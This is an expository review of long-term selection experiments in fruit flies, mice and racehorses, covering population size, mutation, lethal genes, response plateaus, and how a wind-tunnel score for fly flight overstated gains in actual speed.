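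Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968), in the second part of *The effects of population size and selection intensity*, followed the experiment to generation 50. By then, among lines with the same number of flies scored, weaker selection had given the larger total response, as Robertson's theory predicts. But the share of flies kept had only a small effect compared with the number scored. Among lines with the same number of parents, stronger selection gave both a faster response and a larger total. They also reduced the population size of some lines after 16 generations, keeping the selection intensity constant. These sublines immediately fell behind their parent lines and gained much less.

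The theory predicted the details less well. Replicate lines often disagreed, especially those with 10 or 20 pairs, and many responded in irregular waves. Jones and colleagues attribute much of the response to a few genes, or combinations of genes, with large effects. If so, a line's response can depend on whether it keeps or loses a single variant. Even in the first 12 generations, realised heritability ranged from 11% to 22% among the five lines with 10 pairs and 40% selection. A breeder could not have learned much about the effect of population size from one such line.

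Intense selection can also reduce long-term response more than the number of parents suggests. *Optimum selection intensities in artificial selection programmes* (Frankham, 1977) compared a later version of Robertson's theory with published fly results. The theory ranked the treatments well when the number of generations was small relative to the number of flies scored. Over longer periods, lines selected at 20% did worse than predicted and lines selected at 40% did better. Frankham thought the most likely explanation was that intense selection had reduced the effective population size more than the theory allowed for.

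Rapid improvement can coincide with a rapid loss of the variation needed for later improvement. Jones (1969), in *Effects of Artificial Selection on Rates of Inbreeding*, tracked family contributions in three lines with 10 pairs of parents and 20% selection. Effective population size was generally lowest when the lines were responding fastest, and in some generations only a few families supplied much of the variation found five generations later. Members of a good family tend to score well together, so a breeder who picks the best individuals often picks siblings.

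### 1,600 parents against 160

Weber and Diggins (1990) used much larger populations, selecting flies for resistance to ethanol vapour for 65 generations with 1,600 parents per generation in the large populations and 160 in the small ones. At the end, flies from the large populations withstood the vapour for an average of 27.9 minutes, those from the small populations for 19.4 minutes, and unselected controls for 5.0 minutes. Measured against the controls, the large populations gained about 1.6 times as much as the small ones with ten times as many parents.

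ICTS cites this work as showing that the small-effects theory predicts the response at generation 50 well. But the theory does not easily explain the size of the gap at generation 65. If the effective sizes were 1,600 and 160, the small populations should have gained only about 8% less than the large ones, because 65 generations is short compared with either half-life, but they gained 37% less. Even an effective size of 50 in the small populations would account for a shortfall of only about 25%. Some of the rest may have come from rare variants with larger effects, which a small population is more likely to lose. The scale could also matter, since an extra minute of resistance may be easier to gain in flies that are already very resistant.

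The larger populations gained substantially more, but each additional parent added much less gain than in the small populations. The reason is less clear. For a trait affected by many genes with tiny effects, Robertson's limit would be ten times as high in the larger populations, but reaching half of it would take more than 2,000 generations.

### Mutation as a renewing source

Robertson's limit leaves out the new variance that mutation adds each generation. Hill reviewed estimates of this variance for bristle number in flies, obtained by several methods, and found that they were fairly close to 0.001 of the environmental variance per generation. ICTS gives a range of about 0.001 to 0.01 for various traits and organisms.

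Drift removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of the additive variance each generation. If mutation adds an amount VM, gains and losses balance when

additive variance = 2Ne · VM

With an effective size of 50 and VM at 0.001 of the environmental variance, the additive variance settles at 0.1 of the environmental variance, which gives a heritability of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. A selection intensity of 1.4 then produces a response of 1.4 × 0.09, or about 0.13 standard deviations per generation, for as long as the supply of mutations lasts. With an effective size of 1,000, the same mutation rate would maintain a heritability of 67%. The Illinois maize lines had an effective size of at most 22, so mutation at the fly rate would maintain a heritability of at most about 4%, half of what the breeders last measured in the high-oil line.

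Hill reaches the same steady response, 2Ne · i · VM/σ, by following individual mutations. Most new variants, even useful ones, disappear within a few generations because they begin as a single copy. A larger population produces more mutations, and a higher selection intensity gives each useful one a better chance of fixation. In this model, the steady response grows in proportion to population size, whereas the gain from starting variation has diminishing returns. Hill cautions that the proportionality breaks down in very large populations, where the same mutations keep recurring and the steady rate takes extremely long to reach.

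Mutation contributes little at first. The following figures are for an effective size of 50, a selection intensity of 1.4, a starting heritability of 0.3 and very small effects. They show the response per generation, in standard deviations:

| Generation | From starting variation | From new mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
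| 200 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

In this example, the response slows for about 300 generations and then continues at around 0.13, without reaching a plateau. Mutation becomes the larger source at around generation 150. This would happen sooner if genes with large effects were involved, because selection would use up the starting variation faster and large mutations would spread faster.

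The figures also help reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Barton states that responses to selection come largely from initial variation, reshuffled by sexual reproduction. This holds for the total response over the first 100 generations in the example, when starting variation contributes about 27 standard deviations and mutation fewer than 5. Hill argues that mutation must increasingly sustain the longest experiments, which also fits the example, since mutation already supplies a third of the response in generation 100 and its share keeps growing.

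#### Selection in inbred stocks

The most direct evidence comes from populations that begin with almost no heritable variation. Hill describes an experiment by Mather and Wigan (1942), who selected an inbred stock of flies for abdominal bristles over 53 generations. They used only three pairs of parents per generation, giving an effective population size of about 12, and still obtained large responses with sudden jumps. Hill's simulations produce similar jumps when a population occasionally acquires a mutation with a large effect.

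Hollingdale and Barker (1971) used 100 pairs of parents from an inbred stock and kept half of the flies they scored. After 20 generations, when they stopped, the flies had gained only 0.27 bristles. Hill calculated that the expected response was 0.0014 bristles in the first generation, far too small to measure, but would eventually have reached a steady rate of about 0.20 per generation. The experiment ended before mutation could contribute much, because a mutation that appears in generation 15 may need dozens more generations to spread. Hill makes the same objection to several attempts to speed up selection with X-rays, most of which produced little extra gain in 20 generations or fewer.

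Hill cites an experiment that selected mice for body weight at six weeks, starting from a highly inbred line. After 50 generations, the lines selected for high and low weight differed by about 20% of the average. This difference is small compared with responses in ordinary mouse populations, but the experiment was also very small. Together with the fly results, it shows that mutation can supply variation for more than one kind of trait.

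The formula also predicted the response reasonably well in flies that began with plenty of variation. For lines that Yoo selected for abdominal bristle number with 50 pairs of parents, Hill predicted that mutation would produce a steady response of 0.4 bristles per generation. Between generations 50 and 80, the lines gained about 0.3 bristles per generation. Some of the original variation may have remained, so the agreement does not prove that mutation caused the response.

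#### What could stop the supply

The steady response depends on assumptions that selection itself may make false. In *Models of long-term artificial selection in finite population with recurrent mutation*, Hill and Rasbash (1986) assume that mutations are equally likely to raise or lower the trait, that the distribution of their effects stays the same as the population improves, and that natural selection does not oppose them. Bristle mutations in unselected flies roughly meet the first assumption. In a highly selected population, the most common useful mutations may already be fixed, and the remaining ones may reduce fertility or survival. Hill had almost no direct data on mutations in selected populations, so it is uncertain how long the supply of useful mutations lasts.

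If the supply does last, population size matters more than Robertson's theory suggests. Jones and colleagues plotted their 50-generation responses against Ne times i and drew a curve through them, as a theory of diminishing returns would predict, but Hill notes that a straight line would have fitted almost as well. A review of mouse experiments also found a straight-line relationship. Mutation would help to explain this, since its contribution does not level off in the same way.

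Mutation also affects how much a bottleneck, a temporary reduction to a few breeding animals, is likely to limit the response to selection. In the experiments that Hill discusses, bottlenecks reduced the response over the short term, as expected, but not over the long term, probably because much of the later response came from mutations that arose after the bottleneck. A programme can evidently recover from starting with few breeding animals if its population is large afterwards and the breeders can wait. The sublines in the bristle experiment did not recover this way because they stayed small.

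### Splitting a population into groups

A breeder can also divide a fixed number of animals into partly isolated groups and occasionally cross the groups. Each group loses variation quickly, but crossing can restore much of it, as crossing replicate lines can. The breeder can also discard the worst groups before crossing the rest.

Robertson's theory predicts no benefit from splitting a population when the effects of variants add up. Splitting does help with rare recessive variants, because animals with two copies appear more often in a small, inbred group, where the breeder can select them. It might also help if genes interact, since separate groups could arrive at different favourable combinations. Hill doubts that the gain for recessive mutations justifies the trouble, because their chance of fixation is low even in a divided population.

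Experiments have given conflicting results on whether splitting a population into partly isolated groups increases its response to selection. Katz and Young (1975) selected flies for adult body weight and found a larger response in split populations than in undivided ones. A later experiment on abdominal bristles compared an undivided population of 50 pairs with populations split into ten groups, which the researchers crossed every sixth generation. In one version they kept all ten groups, and in the other they discarded the five with the lowest scores before crossing. After three cycles, neither version had outperformed the undivided population.

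The difference between the traits may explain the conflict. Hill describes bristle number in flies as having little non-additive variance, which would limit the benefit of splitting a population, while body weight may depend more on recessive or interacting genes. But this explanation is uncertain even for bristles, because Frankham and colleagues cite an estimate that gene interaction accounted for 18% of the variance in bristle number on one abdominal segment in their strain.

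The bristle experiment also shows what happens to groups that never cross. Over 31 generations, the lines with 50 pairs responded almost exactly as the breeder's equation predicted from the original population. Some lines with only five pairs did better in the early generations, but the average of the five-pair lines soon fell behind and reached a plateau. If the effective sizes were 100 and 10, the small-effects theory would predict 93% of the response expected at a constant rate over that period for the large lines, and only 51% for the small lines. The early lead of the best small lines is also expected from chance, because drift spreads small lines further apart in both directions. A breeder who judged the two designs by their best line after a few generations would have chosen the small lines, which did worse on average in the long run.

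## Fly bristles and running mice: plateaus with heritable variation left

The smallest bristle lines probably stopped responding because drift had removed most of their variation. But some lines stop responding while they still have plenty of variation. Yoo (1980), in *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations*, selected six replicate lines of fruit flies for more abdominal bristles. All six came from the same outbred strain, and each had 50 pairs of parents per generation, chosen from the top 20% of flies. Yoo kept selecting for 86 to 89 generations, then let the lines breed without selection for another 32 to 35.

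The response lasted for at least 75 generations. On average, the lines gained 51 times as much as they had in the first generation. For an effective population size of 100, Robertson's small-effects theory predicts a gain of about 70 times the first generation's by that point.

The individual lines were much less regular than the average suggests. Their responses typically sped up again at least once in later generations, and Yoo found no pattern that would have predicted when. *Regular responses to selection* describes several similar accelerations in fly lines that began in 1953. A late acceleration requires variation that selection could not use before. This could come from a new mutation with a large effect, or from a useful variant that had been stuck beside a harmful one on the same chromosome until reproduction separated them.

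The six lines also diverged, even though they had the same origin and treatment. The differences between them increased until about generation 25, levelled off, and increased again once some lines had plateaued and others had not. By then the differences were larger than most genetic models could explain. Yoo concluded that many genes can affect bristle number, but that each line's response to selection had come from a smaller subset of them.

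When selection ended, bristle number varied widely from fly to fly in most of the lines, and the lines' averages quickly lost much of what they had gained. Lines with no heritable variation would have kept their averages, because it would not have mattered which flies bred. Hill attributes the drop to genes that added bristles but made flies less likely to survive or reproduce. Only some flies in each line carried these genes, so natural selection could remove the genes once the breeder stopped favouring them.

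### Lethal genes that raise the score

The most extreme genes of this kind are recessive lethals, which kill any fly that inherits two copies. Yoo tested two of the flies' chromosomes for them at three stages:

- At generations 14 to 16, ten lethals had a frequency of about 5% or more. Only one of them turned up in later tests.
- At generations 37 to 44, there were ten others. The five most common were still there at generation 79.
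- At generation 79, there were another 15 that were apparently new, and at least four of these were well established.

The major lethals in the second and third tests most probably arose by mutation during the experiment. Some had large effects on bristle number, but those effects did not always explain why the lethals had become so common.

A gene that is lethal in two copies can stop a line from responding to selection if one copy raises the selected trait. Suppose flies without the gene average 40 bristles and flies with one copy average 46. The breeder keeps choosing the flies with the most bristles, so eventually all the parents are carriers. A quarter of their offspring inherit two copies and die, half inherit one copy, and a quarter inherit none. Two-thirds of the survivors are therefore carriers, and the average is 44 bristles. The breeder again chooses only carriers, which gives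 a selection differential of 2 bristles, but the next generation also averages 44.

The trait still looks heritable. If the surviving flies mated at random, the offspring of two non-carriers would average 40 bristles, those of a carrier and a non-carrier 43, and the surviving offspring of two carriers 44. Offspring averages rise with those of their parents, but they rise less at the top, where the breeder is selecting. Reversed selection also works immediately, because breeding only from non-carriers brings the average down to 40 in one generation. The line therefore still has plenty of heritable variation, but selection can't use it to raise the average further.

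If the breeder stops selecting, non-carriers breed as well and natural selection gradually removes the gene. The average falls from 44 to 43 in the first generation and to 42 by the third, which is a loss of half the gain. After ten generations, the average is below 41.

The breeder can easily miss the cause, because flies with two copies may die before anyone counts them. The damage was obvious in another line, which Mather and Harrison selected for high bristle number in an experiment cited by Lerner and Dempster. The line gained bristles fairly regularly for 20 generations, but its fertility fell so far that it was in danger of dying out. In *Selection for a threshold character in Drosophila*, Latter found that flies selected for a different bristle trait quickly lost an appreciable part of their gain when selection stopped.

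Lethal mutations are surprisingly common among those that selection favours. *Spontaneous mutation for a quantitative trait in Drosophila melanogaster* reports on 40 lines that began with no genetic variation and were selected for high or low bristle number over 47 generations. Twenty-five of them responded, in most cases because of a single mutation with a fairly large effect. Of the 30 mutations the researchers detected, ten were lethal. A breeder who scores only bristles will favour any mutation that changes bristle number enough, even if it seriously harms the fly in other ways.

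These genes can also make a line seem more able to respond to further selection than it is. In *Response to selection from new mutation and effective size*, estimates of genetic variance based on the resemblance between relatives were much larger in lines whose response came from lethal mutations. Once such a mutation reaches its maximum frequency, it still adds to the differences between flies but no longer adds to the response.

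The bristle experiment with lines of different sizes suggests how a breeder might recognise the problem. Six of its lines carried recessive lethals that appreciably affected bristle number. These lines had unusually high variance, fell a long way when selection was relaxed, and responded strongly to reversed selection. Any one of these signs could have another cause, but together they suggest that a line depends on genes that natural selection opposes.

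Useful variants may also stop spreading for less drastic reasons. Orozco-terWengel, Kapun and colleagues let natural selection act on three populations of about 1,000 flies in new conditions for 37 generations (*Adaptation of Drosophila to a novel laboratory environment reveals temporally heterogeneous trajectories*, 2012). Some favoured variants became steadily more common, while others increased rapidly and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the effects of these variants may not add up. For example, a variant might be most useful to a fly that has only one copy, or its benefit might shrink as other variants spread.

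### The High Runner mice

The flies reached a plateau partly because natural selection counteracted the breeder's selection. The High Runner mice also stopped improving while they still had heritable variation, but researchers have found no sign of strong opposing natural selection in the mice.

Theodore Garland and colleagues began the experiment with 224 mice from an outbred laboratory strain. After two generations of random mating, they founded four lines to select for voluntary wheel running and four unselected control lines. In each generation, every young adult spends six days in a cage with a wheel, and its score is the number of revolutions it runs on days five and six. Each line has ten breeding pairs. In the selected lines, the researchers choose the highest-scoring male and female from every family, which gives an effective population size of about 35.

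In the starting population, females ran an average of 5,190 revolutions a day and males 4,107, or about 5.8 and 4.6 kilometres. The selected lines eventually ran about three times as far as the controls. Careau and colleagues analysed nearly 18,000 mice from the first 31 generations and estimated when each line stopped improving. They measured the response relative to the control lines because running rose and fell in all the lines between generations, probably with the seasons. The realised heritabilities below are for selection within families, so they are lower than they would be if the breeders had simply chosen the best mice in the line.

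| Line | Start of plateau (generation) | Lead over controls at plateau (revolutions per day) | Realised heritability before plateau | Realised heritability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 6,389 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 18 | 8,353 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 21 | 7,047 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 25 | 7,173 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Line 8 had only six generations of data after its estimated plateau, and a linear trend fitted its response about as well as a plateau did. The other three lines had clearly levelled off.

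#### Was there any variation left?

The selected lines' heritability was 0.13 in the first ten generations, when they were improving, and 0.14 after the plateau. Careau and colleagues also estimated the additive variance separately for each sex in each line after the plateau, and six of the eight estimates were significantly above zero.

Selection reduced the additive variance by about 31% over the first ten generations. Theory predicts a loss of about 20% just because selected parents resemble one another more than randomly chosen ones do, and inbreeding could account for the rest. But this loss happened while the mice were still improving, so it does not explain why they stopped improving.

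The missing response was fairly small, however. With a heritability of 0.14, selection within families should produce a gain of roughly 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of selection differential. The four realised heritabilities after the plateau average 0.04, and their margins of error all include 0.09. The data from the first 31 generations therefore cannot show whether the response had stopped completely or only weakened. The stronger evidence is that the limit was still there at generation 68, when Hiramatsu and colleagues tried to break it.

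#### Was natural selection pulling the other way?

Careau and colleagues tested for opposing natural selection in three ways. Litter size did not fall significantly over the generations in any selected line. Weighting each parent by its number of pups hardly changed the selection differential. After the plateau, the genetic link between running and litter size was close to zero in females and, if anything, positive in males.

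After the plateau, females that ran further had slightly smaller litters (a correlation of −0.15), but this came from differences that were not inherited. For example, running may cause a mouse to lose weight, and smaller mice have smaller litters. The selection differential also declined over the generations, but it remained well above zero. The mice therefore differ from the bristle lines, where the genes that raised the score also reduced survival or fertility.

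#### Had the genetic covariances changed?

A negative covariance between inherited effects can block a response to selection even when each effect varies. A mother can affect how far her offspring run through both the genes she passes on and the care she gives, which also depends on her genes. If the genes that make a mouse run further also lead her to give care that makes her pups run less, the response to selection is smaller than expected from heritability alone.

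Careau and colleagues found such a conflict in the selected lines, but its timing does not explain the plateau. The correlation between the two kinds of effect was −0.68 in the first ten generations, when the mice were improving quickly. After the plateau, it was −0.35 and no longer significantly different from zero. Hiramatsu and colleagues also report, citing earlier work, that changes in the genetic links between running on different days of the six-day trial apparently did not cause the plateau either.

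#### What remained

Careau and colleagues were left with several possible explanations for the plateau. Some variants may increase running most in a single copy, as in the lethal example, but without killing animals that carry two. A line would then keep producing both better and worse runners without its average rising. Harmful recessive variants might also persist at low frequencies and reduce running as the lines became more inbred. The researchers found no significant variance of the kind these explanations require, but the experiment's design made it hard to detect.

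The limit might also be physical, such as how quickly a mouse can lose heat, or motivational, if the brain's reward system cannot respond any more strongly to running. It depends at least partly on conditions, because a high-fat diet with added sugar made selected mice run up to 75% farther. But if the limit is physical, whatever imposes it should also lack heritable variation, and nobody had measured that. Researchers also hadn't relaxed or reversed selection when the lines stopped improving, so some of the most informative tests were no longer possible.

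### Speed against duration

The distance a mouse runs is its average speed multiplied by the time it spends running. A mouse that runs at 25 revolutions a minute for 400 minutes covers the same distance as one that runs at 20 revolutions a minute for 500 minutes, so a breeder who scores distance has no reason to prefer either.

Selection on distance can produce a population of such mice. Variants that increase both speed and duration spread until every mouse has them, and variants that reduce both disappear. Variants that raise one trait and lower the other last longest. They keep speed and duration heritable but add little to the heritable variation in distance.

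Hiramatsu and colleagues found evidence of this change. They estimated the genetic correlation between speed and duration at 0.49 in the starting population, though this was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Over generations 69 to 78, the estimate was −0.86 in line 8. In line 7, duration had too little genetic variation for a reliable estimate.

By then, the heritability of distance with the sexes combined was also close to zero, at 0.02 in line 7 and 0.00 in line 8. Some components of distance were still heritable in one sex, including speed in line 7 females and duration in line 8 males. Both lines had average inbreeding coefficients above 0.7, so drift had probably removed much of the variation as well.

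The trade-off between speed and duration could explain why the limit lasted, but it less convincingly explains why the mice first stopped improving. The negative correlations come from mice bred about 50 generations after the plateau began. Such a trade-off should also reduce the heritable variation in distance, but the lines still had that variation at around generation 25. One of the possibilities that Careau and colleagues could not test may have caused the plateau, with the trade-off and the loss of variation maintaining it later.

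### Crosses that restart a response

Crossing replicate lines restarted the response to selection in Bult and Lynch's nest-building mice. *Genetic differences between populations of Drosophila melanogaster for a quantitative trait* reports that crosses between replicate fly lines selected for bristle number also responded further to selection.

Hiramatsu and colleagues closely modeled their cross of High Runner lines 7 and 8 on the nest-building experiment. They chose these lines partly because neither carried the "mini-muscle" variant, which halves the muscle mass of the hind limbs in mice with two copies and had spread in the other two selected lines. The hybrids' early lead in distance came entirely from running faster. Hybrid females ran faster than the average of the parent lines in all ten generations, and hybrid males in nine. But the females spent less time running than the parental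 average in six of the ten generations.

The cross therefore improved one component without raising the limit on distance. The heritability of duration in the hybrid line was 0.15, so the cross restored some useful variation. But the heritability of distance was only 0.06, which was not significantly different from zero, and the genetic correlation between speed and duration was still −0.58.

The early advantage in speed could have come from variants that one parent line had lost and the other still had, or from the masking of harmful recessive variants. There was no similar advantage in duration, perhaps because the cross broke up combinations of genes that had worked well together in the parent lines.

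The experiments had much in common. Both selected a behaviour within families, used populations of similar size, and reached limits at about the same stage with genetic variation left. But they also differed in ways that could explain the results:

- Bult and Lynch let their hybrids mate at random for three generations before selecting again, which gave the genes from the two lines time to mix. Hiramatsu and colleagues started selecting immediately, partly because they could not keep enough mice to do otherwise.
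- The running lines had gone through 68 generations before the cross, compared with 46 for the nest-building lines, so they had had more time to lose variation.
- Bult and Lynch had four hybrid lines, while Hiramatsu and colleagues could afford only one.
- The traits were different, and a nest may not involve a trade-off like the one between speed and duration.

The running hybrids were selected for nine generations, only just as long as the nest-building hybrids had needed. But if they only needed more time, it is hard to explain why their lead over the parent lines shrank during those generations. The negative correlation between speed and duration is the best available explanation, but the evidence is limited because there was only one hybrid line.

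### The racehorse puzzle

Racehorse breeders have no control lines and can't repeat the experiment, so Hill could measure the plateau since 1950 only roughly, using winning times in the Kentucky Derby. When he was writing in 2008, the race record still dated from 1973. Winning times in the English Greyhound Derby showed a similar pattern.

This is more puzzling because Gaffney and Cunningham (1988) and later studies, cited by Hill, put the heritability of racing ratings and winnings at almost 50%. Gaffney and Cunningham predicted from this that the horses had improved substantially, even though they had noticed that times had not. The estimates could be too high, because the sons of successful stallions may also get better trainers. The ratings also compare horses with one another, so high heritability doesn't show that breeders could make the average horse faster.

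The four explanations that Hill considers all have problems:

- Breeders may not be selecting very strongly. But successful racehorses are in demand as sires and get the best mates.
- Thoroughbreds descend from few founders and may lack variation. But the breed is more than two centuries old, so mutation should have added new variation, as it has in other species.
- Horses may have reached a physiological limit. But cheetahs run faster, and since genes determine a horse's physiology, selection might be able to shift the limit.
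- New mutations may occur but always make horses slower. This is the favourite that Hill calls weak, and he notes that it amounts to another kind of physiological limit. He adds that if breeders also select for appearance, they may reject an odd-looking horse before it has a chance to run.

Trotting horses' times over a fixed distance fell by about 5% in the 20 years from 1976, which shows that racing speed in horses can still respond to breeding. Trotting is a different gait from galloping, though, so this doesn't rule out a limit for gallopers.

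A later British study found that racehorses had improved, so the plateau may be partly a product of the measure Hill used. The Derby provides one winning time a year, and that time depends on the weather, the track and the jockeys' tactics as well as on the horse. A slow improvement across the breed would be hard to see in such a record.

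## Flies selected for speed in a wind tunnel: the measure and the ability

When flies were selected in a wind tunnel, their score rose much more than their flying speed. Racehorses present the opposite problem, since they may have improved without the Derby's winning times showing it. Researchers tested the flies repeatedly over some 500 generations, and the estimate of how much faster they had become kept changing.

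Weber (1996), in *Large genetic change at small fitness cost in large populations of Drosophila*, selected two fly populations for their performance against the wind. Each had an effective size of between 500 and 1,000, and Weber kept, on average, the fastest 4.5% of flies. Over 100 generations, the average "apparent flying speed" of both populations rose from about 2 to 170 cm/s. The gains became smaller but did not stop, as Robertson's theory predicts for populations this large.

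The gain also seems to have done the flies little harm. At generations 50 and 85, Weber tested selected flies in competition and found little or no loss of fitness compared with unselected controls. When Weber stopped selecting in some sublines, their scores hardly fell, whereas Yoo's bristle lines had quickly lost much of their gain. So genes that raised the score but seriously harmed the flies can't have contributed much. Weber also crossed selected flies with controls at generation 75 and selected the hybrids again. Their scores rose in jumps, which Weber took as evidence that chromosomes in the selected lines had combined useful variants from many chromosomes in the original population.

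### What the tunnel scored

Weber described the trait as a composite of attraction to light, activity, flying speed and skill in manoeuvring (quoted in Garland 2003, *Selection experiments*). A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Selection increased flight speed of fruit flies and wheel walking in mice*, less cautiously presents the result as simply faster flight.

The flies moved upwind through a tunnel divided into compartments, toward a light at the far end, and their score for speed depended on how far they got. *Multifaceted, Cross-Generational Costs of Hybridization in Sibling Drosophila species* describes a similar tunnel in another laboratory, with 15 collection chambers joined by passages 12 centimetres long. The headwind increases by 2 cm/s at each chamber. A fly's score depends on the chamber it reaches, whether it stops there because it can't go further or because it doesn't try.

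Accounts of the starting score differ tenfold. Weber gives about 2 cm/s, while Wheeler (2013), in *Flying Speed in Drosophila melanogaster Selected for Fast Flight*, gives about 0.2 m/s (20 cm/s). Wheeler's figure probably has a misplaced decimal point, because Walker, Simons and Weber, in *Selection for increased flight performance in Drosophila melanogaster*, give a starting score below 10 cm/s. The score rose 85-fold from Weber's figure, or 8.5-fold from Wheeler's. Neither increase can measure how much faster the flies could fly. Unselected flies reach 85 cm/s in free flight, so an average of 2 cm/s means that most of the original flies had hardly moved up the tunnel.

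Flies with the same top speed can get very different scores. Suppose every fly can make headway against a wind of 80 cm/s, but half stay near the entrance and score 2, so the average is 41. If a stronger attraction to light gets 90% of them moving, the average rises to 72 without any fly becoming faster.

A fly's progress against the wind also depends on its angle of climb. A fly that moves through the air at 80 cm/s but climbs at 60 degrees has a horizontal speed of only 40 cm/s, so a headwind of 50 cm/s carries it backward. If it climbs at 20 degrees, its horizontal speed is 75 cm/s and it advances at 25 cm/s.

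Garland, who leads the High Runner experiment, describes a similar difficulty in work by Baptist and Robertson, who sorted flies for size by having them walk through narrower and narrower slits. This method selected partly for willingness to walk. Garland's group also decided against breeding mice for low wheel running, partly because a mouse might score low by being too afraid to enter the wheel.

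### Free flight in still air

Marden, Wolf and Weber (1997), in *Aerial performance of Drosophila melanogaster from populations selected for upwind flight ability*, tested the flies outside the tunnel after 160 generations of selection, using a computer system that tracked many free-flying insects in three dimensions. The selected flies flew faster on average than the controls, and on a more level path. But the two groups had almost the same top speed, with a sharp upper boundary at 0.85 m/s, and the selected flies reached their maximum performance much more often.

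Marden and colleagues concluded that selection could readily change how hard the flies tried, or how many of them could reach the population's maximum, but could do little to raise the maximum itself. That maximum looked like a physical limit, because the greatest power the flies produced, 28 watts per kilogram of muscle, was close to the value predicted from the load-lifting limits of larger insects and vertebrates. When training makes a language model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, one can similarly ask whether its maximum ability has risen.

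These flies may well have been able to fly faster than 0.85 m/s. They flew in still air, without the bright light that had attracted them up the selection tunnel. Wheeler also suspects that they were in poorer condition than the flies in later tests, because Marden and colleagues reported that they weighed only 1 mg on average.

The limit is also hard to reconcile with the scores. By generation 100 the average apparent speed was already 170 cm/s, and a fly with a top speed of 85 cm/s can't fly forward against a wind twice as fast. Some flies might have crawled part of the way, as Wheeler saw flies do in a different tunnel, or found slower air near the walls. Otherwise, they must have been able to fly much faster than they did in still air.

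### Short bursts against the wind

High-speed video showed that flies advanced up the selection tunnel in short bursts, so Walker and colleagues measured the strongest wind against which a fly could burst at least 5 centimetres from a screen at the downwind end. This wind speed was 40% higher for selected males than for control males, and 37% higher for selected females than for control females.

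This is much better evidence of greater ability than the tunnel score, because a single successful burst is enough to show what a fly can do. But some of the difference may have come from control rather than power. In the films, flies sometimes seemed to fail because they could not rotate and steady their bodies into the position for fast forward flight. The selected flies were also 32% heavier, and the researchers did not know whether the flies had simply added muscle.

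### Controls that had lost speed

The selected flies and the control lines used in both the still-air and moving-air tests came from the same laboratory stock, which researchers founded in 1981 with flies from Massachusetts. The controls then lived for many years in culture vials, where they did not need to fly to reach food or mates.

Laboratory animals can lose abilities under easy conditions. Huey and Rosenzweig's *Laboratory Evolution Meets Catch-22* describes a stock of hawkmoths that, after more than 33 years in the laboratory, had become large, flew clumsily, and had worse vision. Easy conditions weaken natural selection on many abilities, which may then decline because harmful mutations accumulate or because the animals save energy by not maintaining them.

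Wheeler tested whether this had happened to the control flies by adding two lines founded from wild flies in 2008 and 2009. These lines had spent no more than about two years in the laboratory. By then, the selected lines had been through about 520 generations of selection.

Wheeler tried to motivate all the lines equally. Because the selected flies responded more strongly to light, Wheeler covered the top of the test tunnel with black paper and used the smell of live yeast to attract the flies instead. Scraping the screen behind them encouraged them to take off, and a non-stick coating on the walls prevented them from crawling. The wind began at a speed too high for the flies and dropped in steps, while a camera recorded the flies as they passed. Wheeler used the fastest speed recorded for each fly. On evenings when all six lines produced usable data, the averages were:

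| Line | Males (cm/s) | Females (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, AA1 | 172 | 177 |
| Selected, AA2 | 170 | 170 |
| Recently wild, K45 | 126 | 121 |
| Recently wild, N60 | 136 | 120 |
| Old control, CN1 | 81 | 91 |
| Old control, CN2 | 107 | 119 |

Averaged over both sexes, the selected flies were 73% faster than the old controls but only 37% faster than the recently wild flies. More than a third of the gap between the selected flies and the old controls therefore came from the controls being slower than the recently wild flies.

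The control line CN1 had declined more than the other, CN2. CN1 flies of both sexes were significantly slower than both wild lines, while in CN2 only the males were significantly slower, and only compared with N60. Wheeler concludes that the controls had lost almost as much speed as the selected lines had gained, but this fits CN1 much better than CN2. Wheeler attributes the decline to drift or very weak selection against flight. Flight was equally unnecessary in both lines, so the difference suggests drift played a part.

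The old controls show what happened to the same stock without selection for flight, so the gap between them and the selected flies includes any decline that selection prevented. Wheeler wanted to know whether the selected flies had become faster than their wild ancestors, and the wild lines are better for judging that. But they are only substitutes for those ancestors, because they came from other places nearly three decades later. The original stock had also spent several years in the laboratory before selection began, and if it lost speed during that time, the comparison with wild flies understates what selection achieved.

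#### Lost speed or lost effort?

The controls may have lost some willingness to fly as well as some speed. Wheeler notes that some flies refused to fly at all, especially in the control lines. A fly that waited for the wind to drop could also get a lower score, since it no longer had to fly as fast to move forward.

An earlier, unpublished test by Simons, Weber and Walker, which Wheeler describes, supports this possibility. They tested each fly separately, allowed it up to eight attempts and prodded it from behind with blunt pins. Their selected flies averaged 179 cm/s, close to Wheeler's 172. But their controls averaged 124 cm/s, about as fast as Wheeler's wild flies, while the controls in Wheeler's test averaged only 100. The controls could have become slower between the two tests, or needed more encouragement. Simons and colleagues did not test recently wild flies, so it is unclear how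 much faster the same treatment would have made them.

Wheeler's absolute speeds are also uncertain, because the thesis gives inconsistent figures for the wind calibration and for the time between video frames. The fan settings still support the same ranking. In preliminary tests, the selected flies flew against the wind at settings up to 30 hertz, the recently wild flies up to 25 and the old controls up to 20.

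#### How much could effort explain?

Wheeler's wild flies, which reached about 125 cm/s on average, provide a rough estimate of how far effort alone could have raised the tunnel score. If the original flies could fly that fast, the score could have risen from 2 to 125 just because more flies set out and flew straight into the wind. Only the rise from 125 to 170 would have required faster flies. Selection probably favoured both effort and speed from the beginning, but effort could improve much more.

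Effort may have contributed to later gains too. Walker and colleagues report a score of more than 220 cm/s after 300 generations, well above the speed Wheeler measured more than 200 generations later. The light in the selection tunnel could explain the difference. Wheeler suggests repeating the measurements with a light to find the selected flies' highest speed.

### Heavier flies

Wheeler thinks body weight can probably explain the selected flies' remaining advantage over wild flies. Selected females weighed about 1.9 mg, and females from the old control lines weighed about 1.4 mg. *Drosophila virilis*, a larger species that weighs about 2 mg, has a published flying speed of 225 cm/s, so 172 cm/s is not surprising for flies of this size. But weight does not explain why the old controls were slow, because they weighed about as much as the wild flies.

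The evidence that weight caused the increase in speed is fairly weak. Wheeler found that heavier flies were faster across two selected and two wild lines, but the selected lines also differed from the wild ones in other ways. Any other change that made the selected flies faster would have produced a similar pattern. Wheeler also did not determine whether the flies had more muscle for their size or were larger overall.

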